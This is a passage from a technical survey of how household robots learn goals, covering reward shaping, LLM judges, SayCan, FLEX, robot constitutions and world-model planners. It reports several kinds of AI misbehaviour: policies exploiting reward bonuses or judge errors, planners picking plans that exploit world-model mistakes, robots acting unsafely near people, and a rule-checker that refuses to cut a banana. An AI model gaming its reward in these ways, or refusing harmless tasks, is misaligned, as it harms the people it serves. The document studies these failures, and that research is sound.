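| Cup into the sink | 0 → 1 | 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 1 |
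| Cup out again | 1 → 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0.9 |
| Cup back in | 0 → 1 | 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Weighted total | | 1.81 | 0.729 | |

With the bonus for rises, a robot that leaves the cup in the sink gets 1 point and this one gets 1.81. A robot that repeats the trick forever gets 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.3 points. If clearing the table properly earns a total of 3 points, the highest-scoring policy never clears it.

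The shaping reward in the fourth column follows the formula

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the situation before a step, s′ is the situation after it, and Φ, called the potential, is any score for situations. Here the robot loses points when it takes the cup out. If it leaves the cup in the sink instead, it earns 0.9 and then 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 at each of the next two steps. The weighted total is 0.9 − 0.09 − 0.081 = 0.729, exactly the same as before, so the trick gains nothing.

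Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this works for any potential. Adding up F over an attempt of T steps gives

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the task goes on indefinitely and Φ is bounded, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. If the task ends, engineers can define the final potential as zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best. The paper also proved that any other kind of added bonus can change the best policy unless engineers know more about the environment.

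Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, apply this to a language model's scores. The model splits a task into subgoals and rates from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to the current one, and that rating is used as the potential. They checked the theorem on an example with three situations, where even misleading potentials 10 to 20 times as large as the real reward left the best policy unchanged.

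Bad scores can still make learning very slow, and the paper has no evidence that good scores speed it up. The researchers turned shaping off in their only training experiment because scoring every step on their hardware would have taken weeks. Their proof also has a gap when the agent moves from one subgoal to the next. The formula scores both the start and the end of a step against the old subgoal, so an agent that finishes a subgoal keeps the points for reaching 1 even though it starts the next subgoal at 0. If the planner ever set the first subgoal again, the agent could repeat the cup trick. Scoring the end of the step against the new subgoal would fix this.

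Shaping prevents both the judge's mistakes and its knowledge from changing which policy is best. If the main reward ignores the laptop, no potential can make the best policy go round it, however much the model knows about wine and electronics. Lee and colleagues and Wu and colleagues instead use the judge's score as the reward itself. The judge's knowledge can then change what the robot does, but so can its errors, and a policy may learn to exploit them.

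### Sending doubtful cases to people

Zhang and colleagues list several weaknesses that would matter at the dinner table. Judges that look at only a few frames miss small changes, such as a grip starting to slip. Without a memory of the whole task, a judge can confuse the first plate with the fourth, because picking up each one looks much the same. Speed is a problem too. Wu and colleagues' progress judge took about 0.36 seconds to answer, enough time for a robot running at 50 steps a second to take 18. Their judge for comparing frames, which writes out its reasoning, took seven seconds.

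Sometimes the video doesn't show whether an attempt succeeded, for instance because the gripper hides the glass. Zhang and colleagues point out that a judge that always gives a confident score can be unsafe even if its average error is low, and they want benchmarks to test whether judges can decline to answer. Some of the methods they review have people label only the situations where the model is uncertain or a label would be especially informative. If a judge declined to score one attempt in ten, people would have to mark 120 out of 1,200. Engineers who used TOPReward's probability to measure doubt would have to work out what counts as doubtful for each model, because even successful attempts typically got only about 19%.

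This catches only mistakes on which the judge has low confidence. A judge that ignored the laptop but had high confidence in its labels would never send those recordings to a person. Zhang and colleagues warn that occasional human checks can miss systematic errors in the labels.

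## Stating the goal in language and letting a model interpret it

The owner in the dinner-table example could tell the robot, "Don't spill wine on my laptop." That takes two seconds to say and gives both the object that matters and the reason. If the owner only demonstrated the longer path around the laptop, the robot would have to infer both. Many researchers therefore think the quickest way to learn a person's goal is to have the person say it. A large language model can often fill in what the person leaves out, because it learned from text in which people clear tables, protect their computers and keep their children's drawings.

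### SayCan

A language model with no link to a robot tends to propose things the robot can't do. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, give the example of someone who has spilled a drink and asks for help. The model might suggest a vacuum cleaner to a robot that doesn't have one. Their system, SayCan, restricted the model to a list of skills that the robot had already learned, such as "pick up the sponge", and gave each skill two numbers:

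- its usefulness, which is the probability the language model assigns to the skill's description as the next step in carrying out the instruction
- its chance of success, which a value function estimates from the camera image. If the reward is 1 for completing the skill and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is the probability of completing it.

A skill that fails makes no progress, so SayCan multiplies the two:

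score = p(description | instruction, steps so far) × p(success | current situation)

With invented numbers, the first decision for "clear the table" might look like this:

| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success now | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the wine glass | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Pick up the plate | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Done | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

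The sponge skill scores badly because no sponge is in view. The robot picks up the plate, adds "1. pick up the plate" to the text and scores every skill again. Its gripper is now full, so the chance of picking up the glass falls to almost zero and "take the plate to the counter" scores highest. The robot repeats this until "done" has the highest score.

SayCan uses the formula to choose between skills, and both routes to the kitchen belong to the same skill, "take the glass to the counter", so it can't favor the route that avoids the laptop. Its language model also receives no images. If the list includes "pick up the paper", the model has no information that the paper is a child's drawing.

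Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen where the robot had learned its skills, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills 84% of the time and carried it out 74% of the time. In a real office kitchen, these rates were 81% and 60%. When SayCan ignored each skill's estimated chance of success, only 67% of its plans in the mock kitchen were correct. The drop was largest, from 64% to 18%, for instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and the room. Removing the language model had an even larger effect, as the policy that performed the skills completed none of the 101 instructions when given each one whole.

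The language model caused about two-thirds of SayCan's errors. On long tasks it often ended the task too early, for example after bringing one of two objects. It also had trouble with "bring me a snack that isn't an apple", though prompting it to write an explanation before choosing an action helped.

### From a list of skills to orders in ordinary language

Gemini Robotics ER 2, the reasoning model in Google DeepMind's two-part robot, does the same job as SayCan's language model with far fewer restrictions. It processes live video and writes its own instructions for the VLA in ordinary language. It can also call other tools, including navigation software and Google Search. *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world* (Parada, 2025) describes how an earlier version could use these tools to sort rubbish by looking up the local recycling rules, working out which bin each object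 belongs in, and sending the VLA one instruction per step.

SayCan's only feedback on the result of a step was its next set of success estimates. ER 2 tracks progress on video while the robot moves, and plans the next step at the same time. In Google's tests, the model sorted video frames into five bands of progress, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and was right 57.4% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. When it had to find the moment of an important event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it scored 91.3%, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. A one-second delay could overfill a cup, though it would be harmless if the event were a plate touching the counter.

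Unlike SayCan, ER 2 could leave the drawing out of its plan and add "keep away from the laptop" to the instruction for the glass. It can also ask a person for help when it is unsure. But in the model's official description, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells customers not to use it for safety-critical work, including in places where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property.

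### Turning a remark into something the robot attends to

People can also change the goal after the robot has started. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* advertises that users can redirect the robot mid-action without technical language. If a user calls out "careful near the laptop", the robot has to decide whether this applies only to the current movement or also to later ones, and whether it covers the phone beside the laptop.

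A system called FLEX, from researchers at MIT and New York University, treats such remarks as edits to the list of features in a reward function, which was the weak point of the early methods for inferring rewards. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a language model responds to "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" in three steps:

1. Add. The model decides whether the existing features already explain the remark. If they don't, it names a new one, distance to the laptop, and writes the code to calculate it.
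2. Generalise. It works out the broader intention, to keep liquids away from electronics, and rewrites the feature to cover phones and calculators too.
3. Mask. It goes through the features one by one and removes any that now seem irrelevant, such as distance to a wooden bowl.

The robot then learns the weights of the remaining features from demonstrations, using the maximum-entropy method that Ziebart and colleagues applied to taxi drivers. It uses the remark to determine whether the demonstrator was avoiding the laptop or a chair, and the demonstrations to learn how much the laptop matters.

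The researchers first tested FLEX on a simulated grid. They scored each learned reward function on a scale from 0 (the worst possible path) to 1 (the best).

| Method | Correction that requires only generalising | Correction that requires all three edits |
|---|---|---|
| FLEX | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Only adds features | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Starts with every feature and only masks | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Language model rewrites the list in one go | 0.72 | 0.78 |

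The researchers built these scenarios around FLEX's three edits, so methods that can make only one of those edits were bound to struggle on some scenarios. The comparison with the last row is more informative, because the language model in that row could make all three edits and still did worse than FLEX.

Twelve people then typed corrections for a simulated arm carrying coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball. They rated the methods on performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended consequences. FLEX scored significantly higher on all three than the method that only adds features, but its advantage over the method that only masks was clearly significant only for understanding intent. The study used simulations because some rival methods made the arm move erratically. The researchers also told participants which preference to convey, such as keeping coffee away from electronics,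 so the study didn't test whether FLEX can learn people's own wishes.

According to the paper, FLEX works well for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. FLEX also uses language only to choose features, so it ignores the part of a remark that concerns degree. For example, "Stay even further away from the laptop" should increase a weight, but FLEX doesn't use it that way. Masking is also risky in a home. If an earlier remark had created a feature for drawings, the language model could remove it while dealing with a complaint about the laptop, and people might not notice until a drawing disappeared.

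### Remembering a household's habits

Common sense can't tell a robot which mug belongs to the daughter or that her father drinks tea when he is tired. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, keep such facts as short written notes, stored separately for each user. Their agent works as follows:

1. It searches for notes relevant to the request and the scene. If the request is ambiguous and no note helps, it asks the user and saves the answer.
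2. It acts on the request, the notes and any answer.
3. If the user objects afterwards, a language model decides whether the objection contains a preference worth keeping. It then updates the most similar note or adds a new one.

The researchers tested this with 40 simulated users, each with deliberately unusual tastes. The agent learned from 30 requests per user and then faced 30 new ones without any help. After that, the users' preferences changed, and the agent went through another round of learning and testing. It chose the right object or place this often:

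| Method | First test | After preferences changed |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Memory, with questions before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Memory, with corrections after acting | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Memory, with both | 70.5% | 68.8% |

After the change, the agent that could only ask questions did worse than one with no memory. Its outdated notes made every request look unambiguous, so it stopped asking. Liang and colleagues also prove a general version of this result. If requests are otherwise unambiguous, an agent that learns from corrections needs to make at most one mistake each time a preference changes. Without corrections, an agent's mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of requests.

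One mistake per change matters little when the robot brings the wrong drink, but with the child's drawing, the robot would be corrected only after throwing it away. Language models played all the users in this experiment. The tasks consisted of choosing from a written list of objects and places, so the experiment tested the agent's decisions and not a robot's movements.

Memory helps much less when the agent has to find things by sight. In *Personalizing Embodied Multimodal Large Language Model Agents over Long-term User Interactions*, Lee, Park and Lee (2026) built a memory called POLAR, a graph that links each object in a home to facts about its owner's habits and to records of earlier searches for it. Agents had to search simulated homes for the particular object a user meant, such as one pair of shoes. When one earlier conversation had identified the target, agents using GPT-5 succeeded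 8% of the time without any history and 24% with it. Organising the history into POLAR's graph made almost no difference in these cases. It helped more when habits had changed over time, raising success from 8% with the raw history to 14%. Across five models, success with POLAR was mostly between 20% and 30%, which is far too low for a household robot.

### Written rules for robots

A family's notes cover its own habits. For conduct that should be the same in every home, Google DeepMind has experimented with robot constitutions, which are lists of rules in ordinary language that a model reads before it judges an instruction. The company's researchers had written an earlier one by hand. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, generated theirs from pictures, because people are unlikely to think of every hazard in advance:

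1. They took a frame from a video of an ordinary home or office.
2. A vision-language model proposed a change that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change.
3. The vision-language model described several situations that fitted the new picture, with good and bad instructions for each, and wrote rules against the bad ones. One picture with a chainsaw led to "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
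4. A language model went through the resulting rules and kept each one only if the constitution didn't already cover it and it raised no ethical conflict.

The team then used a language model to revise the rules. The model invents a situation in which following a rule would be wrong, amends the rule to handle it, and repeats. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, for example, forbids a robot to injure a human being, which seems to rule out surgery. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

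Sermanet and colleagues give two main reasons for writing rules down even though a good model may already know them. A shared constitution holds different models to the same standard, including small, fast ones that may not know the rules. People can also read it, argue about it and change it. For example, a factory might require robots to freeze when someone comes near, while a hospital needs them to keep working around people, and a family could add a rule about drawings.

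Five rounds of amendment raised one 32-rule constitution's agreement with people's judgements from 68.7% to 80.6% on ASIMOV, the team's collection of safety questions. These figures average an ordinary test with one in which the researchers told the model to treat good as bad. The constitution with the best average, 84.3%, scored 87.7% on the ordinary test, compared with 83.6% for the same model without rules, so most of its advantage came from the second test. Amendment also makes rules longer. The best constitution had 128 rules and about 300,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel, which undermines the aim of having people read it. Ten rounds of amendment lowered the score of Asimov's three laws.

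Applying rules still takes common sense. In a live test, the checking model correctly objected to using a knife on someone's hand, but it also objected to cutting a banana, citing a rule about fragile items. The researchers don't intend these constitutions for robots that need safety guarantees. *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2* describes later work that trains models to reason explicitly about written constraints for a particular robot body.

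A constitution of this kind checks instructions, so it would allow "Take the wine glass to the kitchen counter," which breaks no sensible rule. The danger comes from carrying the glass over the laptop, a path the VLA chooses without describing it in words.

### Whether the words govern the movement

The main objection to holding the goal in language is that a model may interpret an instruction perfectly and explain its plan well while the arm does something else. In an early example, Ahn and colleagues added drawer handling to SayCan's skills, and it planned all 21 test requests correctly but carried out only a third of them. Those failures were obvious, but when a robot succeeds, it can be hard to tell whether the instruction guided it. If a robot told to "keep away from the laptop" delivers the wine safely, it may have followed the order, or its vision-language-action model (VLA) may tend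 to move along that side of the table anyway.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports*, published in August, examined how well 105 papers on embodied agents support their claims about language. They warn against four inferences:

- A readable plan or scene description isn't necessarily correct, and the robot may not use it. One system they discuss can update its written record of the scene on the assumption that an action worked, without checking.
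- Revising a plan counts as correcting the robot only if the revision changes what it does next.
- Success at a task doesn't show what language contributed. In a VLA called CogACT, changing the part that generates movement altered the success rate substantially, even though the vision-language part stayed the same.
- Feeding language directly into the network that produces movement doesn't show that the robot understands it better, and can make its effect harder to test.

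In 92% of the papers in the audit, researchers changed the language or the way it reached the rest of the system and reported an effect on behaviour. In 81%, they made a matched comparison that addressed the main rival explanation for at least one claim. These figures don't support the strongest version of the objection, that language is mostly decoration. There is much less evidence that robots use language to respond to their own mistakes. Although 52 of the 105 papers describe systems in which new evidence changes later behaviour, only 30 (29%) report a case where the observed result of an action led to a revision that changed a later attempt, whether or not that attempt succeeded.

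These percentages describe papers that Guo and colleagues chose to cover a range of mechanisms, not to represent the whole field. One author did most of the classification, and the team didn't rerun any experiments. A missing test doesn't mean that a system would fail it.

An engineer could cheaply run the test they recommend on the wine glass example, using water and a dead laptop. The engineer would keep the table, the glass and the VLA the same, give the order with and without "keep away from the laptop", then move the laptop and repeat both. If the extra words don't change how close the glass comes to the laptop, the arm isn't following them, however sensible the reasoning model's plan sounds.

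## Planning with a learned model of the world

If a robot chooses its movements by comparing their predicted results, a change in its goal affects its next movement. Suppose the owner adds a penalty for carrying liquid above the laptop. Every path over the laptop then gets a worse score, and the robot takes a different route without new demonstrations or retraining. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has argued since 2022 that machines should work this way. They would learn how the world behaves largely by watching it, use a world model to predict the results of possible actions, and pick the actions with the lowest cost. The cost is like a reward with the sign reversed, and it sits in a separate part of the system where people can change it.

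### From a photograph to a movement

A team at Meta that included LeCun built a planner of this kind for robot arms. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained its world model in two stages. First, an encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video to turn each picture into an encoding, a list of numbers that summarises it. The team hid parts of each clip and trained the network to predict the encoding of the missing parts. Predicting pixels would have forced the network to model unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

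The team then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, including failed attempts. Given the current encoding and a movement of the gripper, the predictor outputs the next encoding. Planning works like this:

1. Encode the current camera image as z₀, and a photograph of the finished task as z_goal.
2. Draw several hundred candidate sequences of actions at random.
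3. Roll each candidate forward, using each prediction as the input to the next: ẑ₁ = P(z₀, a₁), then ẑ₂ = P(ẑ₁, a₂), and so on to the last step, T.
4. Give each candidate a cost, which is the total absolute difference between its predicted final encoding and the goal: cost = |ẑ_T − z_goal|.
5. Keep the cheapest candidates, draw a new batch clustered around them, and repeat.
6. Carry out the first action of the final cluster's average, take a new image and start again.

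Engineers call this search the cross-entropy method. If the only choice were how far to move left or right and the goal were 6 cm to the left, the first batch of candidates might range from 10 cm right to 10 cm left. The best ones might lie between 4 and 8 cm left, so the next batch would be drawn from around that range. After a few rounds, nearly all the candidates would be close to 6 cm left.

Assran and colleagues tested the planner on Franka arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, an earlier model trained to imitate demonstrations. Each result comes from 20 trials.

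| Task | V-JEPA 2 planner | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the gripper to a given place | 100% | 100% |
| Grasping a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasping a box | 25% | 0% |
| Picking up a cup and placing it | 80% | 15% |
| Picking up a box and placing it | 65% | 10% |

The planner had more help on the last two tasks than the table shows. People supplied three photographs for each: the gripper holding the object, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The team also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

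Each action took 16 seconds to compute, even though the planner looked only one action ahead. Picking up and placing an object took 18 actions, or nearly five minutes of computing. With Cosmos, a world model that generates video, each action took four minutes to compute. At that rate the same task would have taken over an hour, but the planner never completed it using Cosmos.

Planning has since become faster, and the models have grown. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) reports 1.2 seconds per planning call on the same type of graphics card. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors with up to eight billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. Prediction error fell along a regular curve as they used more computation, and larger models did better at grasping, lifting and placing objects with a real robot arm. Models with fewer than two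 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object.

### What a picture of a clean table leaves out

People still have to supply the cost, and a photograph of a clean table shows little of what the family wants. V-JEPA 2's encoder divides an image into a grid of 256 squares. Suppose, as a simplification, that each square that differs from the photograph adds 1 point to the cost. The child's drawing covers six squares and a fork covers one. Leaving the drawing where it is adds 6 points, and removing it adds none, whether it ends up on a shelf or in the bin. Removing the drawing therefore lowers the cost more than removing the fork does. Wine in the keyboard might change only one square, so ruining the laptop would add about as many points as leaving the fork on the table.

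The photograph doesn't show the route either. If the planner looks far enough ahead to predict the glass reaching the kitchen, the routes over and around the laptop end in the same image, so it scores them equally. If it looks only a few steps ahead, it chooses the route over the laptop because that brings the glass closer to the kitchen sooner.

An engineer could add the missing concerns:

cost = distance to the photograph + 10 × (seconds with liquid above electronics) + 50 × (drawing moved)

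The owner could then change the weight from 10 to 20 and see the effect at the next decision. The weights could also come from a reward learned from demonstrations or comparisons. But someone has to think of the drawing, the system has to recognise it in an encoding, and the drawing must no longer count as clutter when judged against the photograph.

Goals can also be stated as images or code. Zhang and colleagues note that goal images capture physical details that are hard to put into words, but that people have to prepare them and that a change of viewpoint or layout can mislead the model. Goals written as code are precise, but they require measurements that a robot in a home rarely has.

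*Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* replaced the distance to the photograph with a learned score that also accepts typed instructions. A baseline that used the distance completed 60 of 100 trials across five tasks on a real arm. Planning with the learned score completed 85 with a photograph and 94 with only a typed instruction. An operator could type one instruction after another, and the arm stopped when the score indicated that nothing was left to do. With this method, the owner doesn't have to photograph a clean table every evening, but the score would take the drawing into account only if it had learned to do so in training.

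### Looking further ahead

A robot planning toward a goal image sometimes has to take a step that doesn't make the scene look more like that image. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) describes a real robot arm that had to open a drawer with a cup in the way. Moving the cup aside doesn't make the drawer look any more open, so a planner that looks only a short way ahead is unlikely to choose that step. The V-JEPA 2 planner stalled and succeeded in 3 of 20 trials. The paper's method, which learns from practice which intermediate goals the robot can reach, moved the cup first and succeeded in 12 of 20. Over six tasks, the method succeeded in 26 of 120 trials before 360 practice episodes on the robot and in 64 afterwards.

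A better measure of distance can also help. In simulated arm tasks, *Slot-JEPA* (2026) found that comparing images patch by patch gave weak guidance when the arm was far from the goal. A system that represents the scene as objects succeeded 86.1% of the time, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version of Meta's model. Part of the gain came from a better predictor, which raised success to 58.3% with the patch comparison unchanged.

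When an agent plans further ahead, its errors build up because each prediction becomes the input to the next. If every prediction put the glass 1 cm too far from the laptop, a ten-step forecast could be 10 cm off, enough for the agent to fail to predict a collision. The number of possible plans also grows rapidly with each added step. With ten choices at each step, there are 100 two-step plans and ten billion ten-step plans.

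*LeWAM* (2026) measured the combined effect in Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into position. A planner using the cross-entropy method succeeded 68.7% of the time when the goal was 25 steps away and 2.7% when it was 100 steps away. The success rate of the paper's own model, which jointly learns to predict the world and choose actions, fell from 94.7% to 43.3%. Clearing a table takes far more than 100 steps, so planners like these would need a person or a reasoning model to give them a series of nearby goals.

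### Plans that exploit the model's mistakes

Searching through more plans can lead a planner to choose a worse one. The planner keeps the candidates with the best predicted scores. Some are good plans, but others score well only because the world model is wrong about them. If the model is badly wrong about one plan in 1,000, a search through 9,000 plans will come across about nine such errors, and the planner will favour any that make a plan score unusually well.

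Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this by carrying out the planner's current plan after every round of its search. One simulated task, Wall, involved moving from one room to another through a door. With a released world model called DINO-WM, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

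Tests covered 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8% of such problems.

The world model's predictions gave almost no indication that a plan would fail. On Wall, the predicted cost distinguished failed plans from successful ones about as well as chance. Restricting the planner to movements within the range of the training data helped on Wall, but not in a task with a robot arm and a cube. The failed plans in that task mostly combined ordinary movements in a sequence that the model predicted wrongly.

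The researchers' remedy is to check each plan against its own forecast. A small extra network looks at two successive predicted encodings and estimates what movement would lead from one to the other. If this differs from the planned movement, the planner adds a penalty:

new cost = predicted cost + λ × mismatch

These world models predict one encoding for every five actions. Moving 1 cm to the left five times and moving 5 cm at once end in the same place, so the check compares only the total movement. It raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% and added at most 3.1% to planning time. Even with replanning after each movement, the check raised success on the cube task from 70% to 81%.

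Some of the trouble on Wall came from faulty training data, in which the recorded positions didn't match the pictures. When the researchers retrained a model on corrected positions, it reached 82%. But engineers can't count on finding such an error in every dataset. The experiments were also all in simulation, where a failed plan can't cause physical damage.

This kind of failure can happen even if the robot's penalties match exactly what the family wants. Suppose the robot has a heavy penalty for crossing the laptop, but its world model wrongly predicts that one route misses the laptop by a few centimetres. Making the penalty heavier doesn't help, because the predicted penalty for that route is still zero, and the route looks even better compared with those that the model correctly expects to cross the laptop.

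### Practising inside the model

*DreamFormer* (2026) distinguishes planning at run time from learning behaviour inside a world model's predictions. The Dreamer family of methods learns inside the model, which avoids a slow search before every movement. *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025) explains that Dreamer trains a policy and a value function entirely in "imagination". Starting from an encoded situation, the policy chooses an action and the world model predicts the next encoding and reward. This repeats for a number of steps, and the value function then estimates the remaining reward.

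No robot moves during this training, so learning about spills doesn't ruin real laptops. But the model has to predict how often the glass will tip and what the wine will do, and it has few examples to learn from because careful people rarely spill in the recordings.

Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) present in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recordings alone, without playing the game. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The world model runs in real time on one graphics card and learned mostly from video with no record of the player's actions. This shows that practice inside a model can teach very long tasks, but a game has fixed rules and none of the accidental damage that can happen in the physical world.

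*DreamFormer* applies the same idea to robot manipulation. It learns one world model from recordings of unstructured play, without a specified task or reward, then learns separate skills inside that model from demonstrations and instructions. A similar earlier method, DITTO, needed a new world model for each task.

A policy trained this way can act immediately, but it gives up some of the flexibility LeCun wants. If the owner doubles the laptop penalty, the policy needs more training inside the model before its behaviour changes. It doesn't need more practice in the kitchen if the model already predicts what matters there.

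### Predicting the video and the movement together

In 2026 many researchers turned to world action models, which predict what the robot will see and how it should move. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, built one called DreamZero at NVIDIA from a video generator with 14 billion parameters. Its prediction has two parts:

P(video, actions | past, instruction) = P(video | past, instruction) × P(actions | video, past)

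One network learns to generate, in effect, both a short video of the task going as instructed and the movements that would produce what the video shows. After each burst of movement, real camera images replace the predicted ones, so errors in the video don't build up over the whole task.

The team trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of varied recordings of a two-armed robot and tested it in new places with new objects. On familiar kinds of task, its average score, which gives credit for partial progress, was 62.2%, compared with 27.4% for the best VLA. On tasks missing from its training data, such as untying shoelaces, the scores were 39.5% and 16.3%. On a single-armed robot, DreamZero made 49% progress on unfamiliar tasks but finished only 22.5% of them.

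Generating video is slow. The first version took 5.7 seconds to produce 1.6 seconds of movement. The team cut the time to about 0.15 seconds by using a much more powerful processor and generating the video less precisely.

DreamZero also learned to clear a table by putting five pieces of rubbish in one bin and five pieces of tableware in another. After 40 hours of demonstrations, it did about as well as the VLAs. It generates a video of one future that fits the instruction and its training, then carries it out without comparing alternatives. Most of its failures came from the video, because the robot closely followed whatever the video showed. In this task, it could easily mistake a child's drawing for rubbish, and it has no objective function to which designers could add a penalty for moving the drawing.

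### Whether the robot needs to imagine the future

A robot may not need to generate a video before each movement. In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict both video and actions, then skipped the video prediction when the robot was acting. The model succeeded 91.8% of the time on more than 50 simulated two-armed tasks, while two versions that still predicted the future when acting scored 90.6% and 91.3%. Skipping this step reduced the delay from as much as 810 milliseconds to 190. A version trained without video prediction succeeded 83.8% of the time on the simulated tasks and only 10% of the time on a real robot folding towels. The researchers concluded that video prediction helps mainly by teaching the network how the world works.

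Those simulated tests resembled the training data. In November, *iWAM* (Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on three real tasks in unfamiliar surroundings, with 20 trials each. Using the same video generator, a model of the Fast-WAM type succeeded 13.3% of the time, and one that generated the future first succeeded 80% of the time. The faster model sometimes moved objects unrelated to the instruction. On a simulated benchmark with altered objects, positions and instructions, the average gap was only three to seven points, so the benefit of generating the future first varies greatly with the setting.

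Kapoor and colleagues then found a way to keep most of the benefit without producing the video. A video generator turns random noise into a clip over many steps. Their method trains a network to take a shortcut through those steps, and gives the policy the network's internal features after a single pass. During training, they work back from each recorded clip to the noise that would have produced it, so the features match the movements the policy is learning. This model succeeded in 51 of the 60 real trials, compared with 48 for full video generation, and took about a sixth of the time in simulation. This result probably matters more for a household robot than the near tie in familiar settings, because the robot will often face unfamiliar rooms.

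A robot could also generate several futures and pick the best, which would bring back an explicit choice. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Quality*, tested this in simulated kitchens with a world action model called Cosmos Policy. They saved 48 situations, tried 16 actions from each, and let the same policy finish the task after each action. Random choices succeeded 68.9% of the time. Choosing an action that led to success whenever there was one would have raised this to 79.2%, but choosing by the scores they tested achieved little of that gain.

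In 42 of the 48 situations, the choice of action made no difference because all 16 actions succeeded or all 16 failed. In a separate test, one score from a vision-language model was the same for every option in 60% of decisions, and another was the same for every option in 79%. Generating more futures helps only if they differ in ways that matter and the scores reflect those differences.

### Testing policies in a video model

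Engineers can also use world models to test a policy that chooses its actions another way. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team used Veo 2, Google's video generator, to test VLAs before trying them on a real robot. The team trained Veo further on robot recordings. Veo generates what four cameras would see next, based on the current images and the robot's planned positions. The policy responds to these images as though they were real, and the loop continues for eight seconds.

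The team checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials with eight versions of a policy on five tasks. People marked the generated videos as successes or failures. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, though it predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. It is therefore more useful for choosing between two policies than for estimating how often either will fail.

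The researchers also used an image editor to add new objects and backgrounds to the starting pictures, then recreated the scenes with real props. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that extra toys on the table would hurt performance least, a changed background more, and an unfamiliar object to handle most. The videos also helped explain the failures. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the arm reached for a banana.

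The same method exposed dangerous behaviour. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand as it reached for the block. When told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors. The team reproduced both failures on a real robot with props. Checking the instruction alone would probably have missed them, since closing a laptop is usually harmless.

An engineer could edit a photograph of the family's table to put the wine next to the laptop, then watch what the policy does in a video generated by Veo. But an eight-second video is long enough to show the six-second shortcut and not the ten-second route around the table. If the shortcut spills wine once in 200 crossings, the engineer would need about 600 simulated crossings for a 95% chance of seeing at least one spill. Someone would have to watch 80 minutes of video, and a spill would appear only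 if Veo had learned how a full glass behaves. Choromanski and colleagues report that Veo still simulates contact between the gripper and small objects poorly, and that objects sometimes appear from nowhere.

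## Can a person's behaviour reveal the person's goal?

Researchers who infer reward functions or build assistance games treat a person's behaviour as evidence of the person's goal. Physical Intelligence's method doesn't depend on that inference. If the people judging the robot's attempts approve of how it clears the table, it doesn't matter why the demonstrator went round the laptop. The schools therefore disagree first about whether a robot can recover such reasons at all.

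### Many rewards, one behaviour

Ng and Russell pointed out that any behaviour is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere. The noisy-choice model easily rules out this reward, because someone with nothing to gain would choose at random. They would go round the laptop half the time, so the chance of doing so ten times in a row would be 1 in 1,024.

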